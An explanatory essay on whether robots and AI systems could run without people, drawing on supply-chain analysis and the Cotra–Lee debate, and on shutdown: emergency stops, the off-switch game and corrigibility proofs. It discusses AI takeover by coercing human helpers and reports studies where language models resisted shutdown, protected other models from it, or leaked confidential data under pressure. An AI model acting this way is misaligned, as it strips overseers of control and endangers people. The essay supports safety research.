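Robots may not need humanlike hands to reduce the need for human help. Most working robots still pick things up with two parallel fingers or suction cups, and shippers have adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups grip it well. A company can change the product or its packaging to suit the robot, just as it can rearrange a building. Brooks's argument matters most for humanoid makers' hope that their robots could take over any manual job without such changes.

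### Evidence that human help had fallen

To show that its robots needed less help, a company would have to publish their interventions per hour and output on the same job over at least several months. It would also have to count all the time people spent helping, including remote staff and repair technicians. A fall from 1.8 interventions an hour to one a week, at the same speed or faster, would be a real change. If the rate stayed low when the fleet doubled or the factory switched to a new part, careful preparation or a team of engineers nearby would be unlikely to explain the result.

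It wouldn't take long to estimate how often a fleet's robots need help. If they work for a combined 300 hours with no intervention, an observer can be about 95% confident that they need help less than once every 100 hours. Fifteen robots on eight-hour shifts would reach 300 hours in two and a half days, although it would take much longer to see how they coped with new parts and worn joints. A customer or regulator could check the count, much as regulators already collect reports of driverless-car crashes. Companies may keep their intervention rates secret from competitors, but a buyer who can't see the rate should assume that the robots still need regular help.

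## Whether machines could keep themselves running without people

A robot that got through every shift without human intervention would still depend on the people who make its spare parts and keep the electricity on. This gives people some protection, because a machine that harmed enough of them would eventually stop working. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI system that can't replace people stays vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity and may run in a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or cut off.

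A machine's dependence on people restrains it only if it plans far enough ahead to need future supplies. If a data centre had three days of fuel for its generators, a program that could achieve its goal in one day would lose nothing if the power failed on the fourth. Even a machine that did plan ahead would need only the people in its own supply chain, so it could still harm everyone else.

AI systems' dependence on people protects people better against extinction than against an AI takeover. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines AI as self-sufficient if AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before they could do this would destroy themselves too. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems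 can do, also warns that AI systems might take over the world while they still relied on people for physical work. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building whatever they lacked.

### The supply chain behind one robot

Suppose a warehouse humanoid's elbow fails because the actuator that moves the forearm has broken. A technician replaces the actuator with a new one, which a factory has assembled from a motor, a gearbox and bearings. The motor needs copper wire and strong magnets, and the magnets usually contain rare-earth metals, so the repair also depends on smelters and mines.

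The battery also wears out. If its cells last 2,000 cycles, a robot that charges 4.8 times a day needs a new battery after about 14 months, even if it reliably finds the charger.

Of a robot's parts, chips have the longest supply chain. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of the industry, starts with mines that supply quartz, gallium and rare earths. Other plants refine these minerals into very pure silicon and special gases, and others make the blank wafers and the masks that carry the circuit patterns. Only then can a chip factory etch the circuits. Some stages have very few suppliers. According to *From Sand to Superintelligence*, a self-published guide, two mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina produce the world's purest natural quartz, which manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon. Machines running without people would have to replace tools like these crucibles as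 well as their own parts.

| What the robot needs | Where it comes from | Some of the work people do |
|---|---|---|
| A new elbow | Motor and gearbox factories, smelters, mines | Diagnose the fault, fit and wire the part, maintain mining equipment |
| A new battery | Cell factories, chemical plants, mines | Fix stopped production lines, inspect cells, drive lorries |
| Chips | Quartz mines, silicon refineries, wafer and chip factories | Adjust and repair the machines that make them |
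| Electricity | Power stations and transmission lines | Repair turbines, climb pylons, clear fallen trees |

The industries in this chain also depend on each other. A chip factory needs electricity, and a power station's control system needs chips. Machines could run on stockpiled supplies for a while, but to last they would have to do every essential job in these industries or find a way to do without it. Being unable to do one such job could therefore stop them, whether it now employs a few hundred people or millions.

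### From von Neumann to the Moon

In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that could build a copy of itself. It would sit in a large store of spare parts and follow instructions on a tape, using an arm to pick out parts and assemble a second machine. The first machine would then copy its tape and give the copy to the second, which would otherwise have no instructions for building a third.

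Von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce in principle, but he assumed that its parts already existed. He needed perhaps only eight kinds of parts, some for logic and some for movement. Most of the work an industrial economy would have to do for a real machine is making those parts from rock.

*Advanced automation for space missions* summarises a 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara that considered four future missions, including a lunar factory that would grow and replicate itself. The design had mobile machines that melted lunar soil into paving, robots that cast parts from molten rock or metal, and a canopy of solar cells for power. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the chapter on the factory, proposes that it should build duplicates that could replicate in turn, but also that it should be "remotely controlled", which would have kept people in charge.

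The engineers' main difficulty was closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 90% of a copy by weight. Each copy then needs ten tonnes from Earth, and a thousand copies need 10,000 tonnes. People on Earth could stop the factories from multiplying by withholding those supplies. The lunar designers thought it might be practical to keep sending computer chips, which they compared to vitamins. Chips are light, so they would cost little to transport, but the factory would depend completely on people for its control systems.

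Machines could probably make all their own parts more easily than they could control the work without people. About a dozen kinds of machine tool can make nearly all of one another's parts, but people still have to direct the cutting and assemble them. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering paper from 1980, set out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate a system that could copy itself. More than 40 years later, nobody has built one. A more recent plan for lunar industry, which Jack Clark describes in his newsletter, has six generations of equipment. The first makes gases, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the last makes all its electronics locally.

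### Robots that take in new parts

Engineers have built robots that can add and replace parts if the parts are simple enough. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for what they call a robot metabolism. A robot must grow using only its own abilities or the help of robots made of the same components. People may supply it only with energy and with robots or robot parts.

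The robots are built from "Truss Links", 28 cm bars that can stretch to 43 cm and have a magnet at each end. In the main experiment, six bars crawled together on the floor to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, and these two shapes then joined. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

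The robot could also replace a failed part. Each bar contracts and lets go when its battery runs low. The tetrahedron found a fresh bar, attached itself to it, and dropped the dead one, which rolled away down the slope. It then toppled over twice to get into position, and about six minutes after the start it was walking with the replacement.

A person controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment. Folding the tetrahedron took 37 attempts while the researchers adjusted the floor and the obstacle and the operator learned the controls. After the last adjustment, the operator succeeded on the sixth try. In another test, one robot lifted other bars into a tetrahedron in three of ten attempts, once the researchers had settled on a setup. Wyder and colleagues also simulated 2,000 runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The bars formed the flat shape that comes before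 the tetrahedron in 44% of the runs, but never the tetrahedron itself. The researchers infer that, given more time, bars could "grow" even if they acted at random. That may be true of this simulation, but a robot would need to do much more to notice a fault in its elbow and fix it.

Like von Neumann's machine, the robot in the experiment depends on a store of ready-made parts. Each bar contains bought motors, batteries and electronics and costs more than $200 in materials, so the seven-bar robot used at least $1,400 worth of other people's products. When one of its batteries died, the robot replaced the whole bar but could not repair the old one. Swapping modules could still be very useful, because it reduces repair to a movement that a clumsy robot might manage and moves the difficult work to the factory that makes the modules.

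### Robots that help to build robots

UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, began work on 12 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). The company describes its method as "robots building robots" and says the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, making its yearly target of 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days, so meeting the target wouldn't require the factory to run day and night.

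These are still targets. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the evidence for the ten-minute pace comes from a simulation and from operations that began very recently. MixNews adds that the pace doesn't show how long one robot takes to build, since many can be at different stages at once.

UBTECH's own robots mostly move things. Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports that the company's Cruzr robots load and unload pallets and handle materials. For final assembly, the factory uses robot arms, lifting aids and turning worktables. Each robot has more than 2,000 fasteners, which automatic stations drive. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that special-purpose machines and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. UBTECH hasn't disclosed the robots' share of the work, so outsiders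 can't tell how much labour they save.

Another Chinese production line for humanoid robots, which opened in March 2026 as the country's first "fully automated" one, also employs people. According to Xpert.Digital, an industry blog, engineers adjust its workstations by hand, wire the delicate electronics and clamp finished robots into their test harnesses. Wiring is hard for robots because cables bend. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to assemble wiring in car factories for at least another eight years.

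Even if robots did all the work in UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, the company would still rely on suppliers for many parts. Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice president, told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage. In NASA's terms, a factory that assembles bought motors, batteries and chips has low closure, no matter how few people work in it.

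### Two forecasts, forty years apart

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon machines could keep themselves running without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and had written in January 2026 that it might come within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has reported on driverless cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

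Part of the disagreement is about whether hardware or software holds back today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware falls well short too, especially the hands, for much the same reasons Brooks gives.

One way to test the two explanations is to have a skilled person steer the robot. If the operator can wire a motor with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the software is the limitation. If the operator can't, better software alone probably won't help. Success on a narrow task doesn't settle the question. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. Their maker says they do this correctly 97% of the time, but that figure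 covers only one kind of product and one kind of fabric.

Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned machines with features such as bigger knobs. He is more concerned about durability and repair than about hands. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. He points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed about to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits.

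Durability matters even more without people, because robots would have to do their own repairs and build their own replacements. Suppose making a robot takes 3,000 hours of human labour, including its share of the work in mines and chip factories. Robots that work at half the speed of people would need 6,000 hours. Suppose also that each robot works 4,000 hours a year and needs six hours of repairs by another robot for every 100 hours it works.

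| Robot's working life | Hours it works | Hours for its repairs | Hours to replace it | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12,000 | 720 | 6,000 | 5,280 |
| 18 months | 6,000 | 360 | 6,000 | −360 |

The longer-lived robots have time left to run power stations and build more robots. The others wear out faster than they can build replacements, even if they do nothing else. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real figures. But they show why a robot can be profitable for an employer, who buys replacements made with human labour, long before a population of such robots could keep itself going without people.

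### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's next objection concerns tacit knowledge, or skill that people haven't written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from producing a particular fault.

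Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on these jobs because it is profitable, so the machines may already have the knowledge by the time they need it. Cotra adds that AI systems may also become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the remaining jobs would make a chip factory run much faster, because he expects most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese chipmaker, can supply, and a shortage of trained people could hold back new plants.

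The personal blog post *silicon leash* goes further than Lee, arguing that chipmaking will make even a superhuman AI depend on human cooperation for at least a decade, because nobody can extract tacit knowledge from experts who refuse to help. The argument holds up well if an AI seizes power suddenly, but much less well if the experts have already spent years teaching machines to do their jobs, as Cotra expects, so whether that teaching comes before a takeover matters more than how difficult the knowledge is.

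### Jobs scattered across the world

Lee also thinks that the last tasks that need people will be hard to gather in one place. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawl under a floor to connect one. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine, even if a robot does 99% of the work there.

Suppose the supply chain includes 50,000 such sites, and each needs one person on duty at all times. If each person works 40 hours a week, staffing the sites would take 210,000 people, even if each spent most of the shift waiting. Making the robots better at the other 99% wouldn't reduce that number.

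Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks together. She compares them to language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with separate methods, but a single kind of training later produced systems that could write essays, hold conversations and write code. Physical work might follow the same path, from the fixed arm to the driverless car to a robot that can do almost any job in a mine. The comparison is reasonable, but language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and there is no similar record of people repairing mining equipment.

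### How fast factories could make the robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid that can do what a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He gives the example of Waymo, whose cars already drive themselves but which still needs years to expand. Cotra asks whether people should simply extrapolate the trend once capable robots exist and production doubles every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably as output grows, but says it is much harder to predict when a robot will be reliable enough to be worth making in such numbers.

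City News Service reports that Chinese shipments of humanoids should rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, the total from 2026 onward would pass 100 million in 2036. If they grew by 40% a year, it would take until 2045. So production could grow fast enough to meet Cotra's date, but the robots would also have to become capable during that growth. If factories spent the first eight years making robots that couldn't do the wiring, they would have to upgrade or replace many of them.

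Automation could speed up manufacturing. *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, an analysis of economic growth, argues that once machines do all the labour, the limit on growth is how quickly factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Growth could then be much faster than a labour shortage allows. This doesn't help in the earlier period, when people still have to do the work that machines can't.

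Cotra sees a second route that avoids humanoids. Very intelligent AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratories until they had invented tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could take decades. The work at Liuzhou and the Truss Link experiments don't provide evidence about this route, which depends on how quickly such systems could invent new technology.

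### How many people the machines would still need

Complete self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra suggests watching for a weaker one, a fall in the number of people needed to keep the AI systems running. She guesses the number is now in the tens of millions, and Lee agrees. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, AI systems trying to take over could threaten or persuade enough people to help them.

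If one person in 10,000 were willing to help the machines, they would have about 800,000 helpers worldwide. That is too few to replace tens of millions of workers, but far more than enough if the machines needed only 10,000 and some of the helpers lived in the right places. A small workforce is also easier to guard and would find it harder to organise a strike unnoticed.

The skills these people need matter as well as their number. In Cotra's example, an AI system directs unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would need far more than a thousand workers. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. If the workers only had to follow instructions, the system could replace anyone who refused. They would have much less power than a chip engineer with rare knowledge, who can bargain or sabotage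 the work.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests another measure: how far output would fall if nobody worked. In every major sector, it would still fall by 100%. Even a farm with excellent tractors and harvesters would produce nothing, because the machines would stand still without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce something by themselves, however little. A sector can be 99% automated and still fall short of adequacy if the last 1% includes a repair that every machine eventually needs. Reaching adequacy may also be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its whole operation to machines that could barely manage it.

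### What would change their minds

Both of them would watch robots over the next two or three years. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. She also wants graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make, and wants to know whether a hundred million dollars could buy a great hand today. If machines didn't take over more of the work in chip factories and power production, she would conclude that progress was slower than she had thought. To check, somebody would have to count which jobs in the chain people still do, then count again later.

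Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoid robots improved faster than he expects in price, capability and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would also move him that way, even if the robots weren't very good. But rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would support his own view, because he expects companies to combine specialised machines with people who carry parts and fix breakdowns.

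The figures so far partly support both Lee and Cotra. If Chinese humanoid shipments more than triple in 2026, that will be the kind of rise Lee said would count against him. But Global Times reports that China produced 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of the year, about ten times the number of humanoids expected for all of 2026, and Le Fil Robotique still describes the fixed arm as the dominant economic choice. Shipments are also weak evidence about repair, which may be the harder part of Lee's test. A robot that could diagnose and replace another's elbow in a working factory, month after month and without a technician, would be better evidence for Cotra than another 10,000 robots shipped from Liuzhou.

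## Whether an autonomous machine would let itself be switched off

Machines that rely on people for parts and electricity would eventually stop if people withheld them, but someone standing next to a faulty robot needs it to stop within about a second. Most industrial robots have a red stop button that works whatever the main program is doing. Whether a robot would "let" anyone switch it off matters only if its software can affect the button, the person who presses it, or what happens afterwards.

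### What an emergency stop does

On a factory arm, the emergency stop cuts power to the motors but usually leaves the computer on. Electricity normally holds the joint brakes open, so they clamp shut when the power is cut, and the arm freezes instead of sagging. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that overrides the robot's other controls. A person must reset it by hand, and the reset alone must not set the robot moving again.

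ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops on machinery, allows a stop either to cut the motors' power immediately or to use the motors to halt the machine and then cut their power. Engineers usually put the stop on a separate circuit or a small safety computer so that a mistake in the main program can't disable it.

Cutting the power isn't always safe. An arm that holds a car door with suction cups may drop it when the pump stops. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so it falls over without power. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm hits the floor with as much energy as a 56 kg sack dropped from a metre. Kneeling before the motors lose power would be safer, but then the stop depends on the balancing software, which may be the part that has failed. An enclosure like the one around Digit at Schaeffler's factory helps, because the robot can fall without hitting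 anybody.

A driverless car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. Pulling over is usually safer, but not always. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over.

Humanoids and driverless cars need software to help them stop safely. If that software chooses actions by their expected results, its designers have to make sure that cooperating with a shutdown has the best expected result.

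### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a robot would let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot can do something that affects a person, but it doesn't know whether the person would want it to. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds an imaginary first move, in which nature sets the value of the action. Only the person knows this value. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person.

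Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Then

value of acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who never makes a mistake, the person will allow the action when it is good and prevent it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Even though the robot expects the action to be good, it does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

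Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A robot with this aim never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and it gains whenever it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Then

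value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Once *e* exceeds 0.4, deferring is worth less than 2 and the robot prefers to act alone. At 0.5 the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, so the robot would have no more reason to protect its off switch than to protect a switch that is triggered at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. But they don't think a robot should defer to everybody. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. This is a good reason to choose carefully who has the switch, though the toddler's parents could still have one.

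### A robot that is sure of itself

The robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in the example, a robot that expects its action to be good will act alone if the person's error rate is higher than the robot's estimated chance of being wrong.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Human error rate above which it acts alone |
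|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident that its action is right would override a supervisor who made one mistake in 50 decisions. Even with a faultless supervisor, it gains only 0.1 by waiting. In the game, the robot loses nothing by waiting for the supervisor's answer, but a warehouse robot would lose time. If the delay lost it more than 0.1, it would have no incentive to wait.

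Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to defer. If the bad outcome were worth −500 instead of −10, the 99% confident robot would defer to anyone who made the wrong decision less than about a third of the time. A robot can therefore be fairly confident and still have good reason to accept correction, as long as its software correctly represents how bad a mistake would be.

The main objection is that designers may get this wrong. The game is part of a wider theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot serves a person's goals while learning what they are. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors can remove such a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the programmers list five things a warehouse owner might care about but forget the safety of people in the aisles. If driving on is best for all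 five, the robot is certain that it should drive on, and a worker pressing the button gives it no reason to reconsider.

Carey would prefer a robot that obeys shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the programmers have made mistakes elsewhere. A factory arm with an emergency stop on its own circuit comes close to this. A humanoid would also need a reliable module to make it kneel.

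A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the person wants. It warns against building robots on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. The robot in the example is only 60% confident and still ignores a person who is wrong 45% of the time.

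*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will obey shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. The robot might still obey when these conditions don't hold, but the proof doesn't cover some of the cases where a stop button is most useful, such as when a worker presses it after seeing a child hidden from the robot's camera by a rack.

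Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In a warehouse, such a robot would keep asking for help, which is what its owner was trying to avoid. The researchers also point out that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might block the switch, find out more for itself, and only then decide whether to stop.

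Another approach is to rank the robot's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across the situations it covers, no single reward score can guarantee all five properties researchers want in a machine that accepts correction. It proposes separate scores in a strict order, so that the robot considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements.

The warehouse carrier that could block its own stop button shows why the order of its goals matters. A penalty of ten racks was enough to deter it with 200 racks left to move. With 1,000 racks left, the same 5% chance of a press would mean an average loss of 25 racks, which is more than the penalty, so blocking the button would be worthwhile again. If leaving the button alone ranked above moving racks, no number of racks could outweigh it. The designers would still have to define every kind of interference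 with the button.

Mirsky argues that robots should sometimes refuse unsafe orders, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. This doesn't conflict with an off switch, because the dog refuses by staying still. A harder case is Mirsky's example of a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence during a fire to take explosives out of the building. A supervisor who saw only a robot smashing a fence would probably press the stop button, and might be wrong to do so. The button should still work, because a button that needs the robot's agreement offers no protection when the robot's judgement is faulty.

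### Tests with real robots

Researchers have begun to let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, control robots. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a model had to patrol a room using a robot dog. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent the dog movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

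When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to show that the model resisted less when it controlled a real machine, because the true rate for the physical robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance, but some remained in the simulation.

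The test shows that a language model controlling a robot can act against a shutdown that it detects in advance. But the red button relied on software to shut the robot down, so the test doesn't show that the model could defeat a proper emergency stop, in which a separate circuit cuts the motors' power whatever the model does.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs (2025) tested in *Butter-Bench* how well language models could run a small wheeled robot in an office. They gave six models six tasks connected with delivering butter, such as finding the right package and taking it to someone. Each model tried each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts, while three people who steered the robot remotely averaged 95%.

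One Butter-Bench task required something close to deferring in the off-switch game, although the benchmark didn't test shutdown. The robot had to wait until a person confirmed that they had picked up the butter. The models did this in 3 of 30 attempts (10%), compared with 67% for people given the same task. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. A robot can therefore bypass a person without any incentive to do so, because its software is bad at waiting for an answer.

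The best-known episode happened while the researchers were still developing the test. The robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned, but it kept receiving the instruction to dock. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of melodramatic text, including a mock therapy session and a musical about failing to dock. The text is weak evidence that the model feared running out of power, because it was full of jokes and borrowed film lines, and language models can write about fear on request. The researchers couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

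Sharrock and colleagues then tried to pressure the models with a low battery. They led each model to believe that its charger was broken and offered to fix it in exchange for confidential information on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to send one but revealed where the laptop was. These responses don't show that the low battery made any difference, because there was no comparison with a fully charged robot.

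Later models are better at controlling robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of its Claude models on a different set of tasks. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The models did much better when they supervised ready-made control software than when they controlled the joints directly.

People had good reason to stop the robot in these tests, though the tests didn't measure resistance to shutdown either. When Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a real robot dog, it decided that a small bin was out of the way and walked into it. The dog caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the dog. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door, and people had to stop the robot.

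Berman and colleagues also report that models that controlled the joints directly could produce only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A robot walking at a metre a second could travel up to five metres between commands. A stop command therefore shouldn't have to wait for the language model's next decision, even if the model always obeys.

### Survival or an unfinished task

The robot dog's behaviour has two main explanations. The model may have a drive to keep itself running, or it may be trying to finish the patrol because its instructions don't make clear that shutdown comes first. A good test would use situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

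| Situation | If the model has a drive to survive | If it is trying to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes halfway through the task | It resists | It may resist |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | It resists | It complies |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown first | It may still resist | It complies |

Most of the evidence comes from software that doesn't control a robot. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown to complete a simple task. Their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where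 developers generally set standing rules, than in the user's message.

Other researchers reran a version of this test with three models. All three complied every time when the instructions put shutdown ahead of everything else. They also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Both results fit the unfinished-task explanation much better than they fit a strong drive to survive.

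But clearer instructions don't always work. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. These models may have given the task more weight than the instruction, or treated the shutdown as a puzzle to solve. The experiments also can't rule out that a weak preference for staying on contributed.

In University of California research reported by Fortune (2026), language models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. This complicates the choice between the two explanations, because protecting another model needn't help a model survive or finish its own task. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying patterns in human writing, where people often protect each other, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, the owner of a robot fleet shouldn't rely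 on one language model to shut down another.

The explanation about unfinished tasks currently has better evidence, but it is only partly reassuring. The argument about instrumental goals doesn't depend on a drive to survive, and a robot that resists shutdown to finish a patrol could hurt someone just as badly. The explanation also suggests useful precautions, such as giving robots tasks with a definite end and instructions that put shutdown first.

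More capable models have since succeeded those in the shutdown experiments, so the exact rates may be out of date. Results from software agents also don't transfer directly to robots. If an agent broke out of a test meant to isolate it, that would show it could cross limits people had set, but not that it could control a robot well or would resist someone switching the robot off.

A robot is also easier to isolate than a program that can move between computers, because a person who can reach it can cut its power by hand. That works for one robot dog in an office, but the owner of thousands of robots spread across a city would have to stop most of them by radio. Each robot would need a receiver that could cut power to the motors or bring them safely to a stop without going through the software that runs its task.
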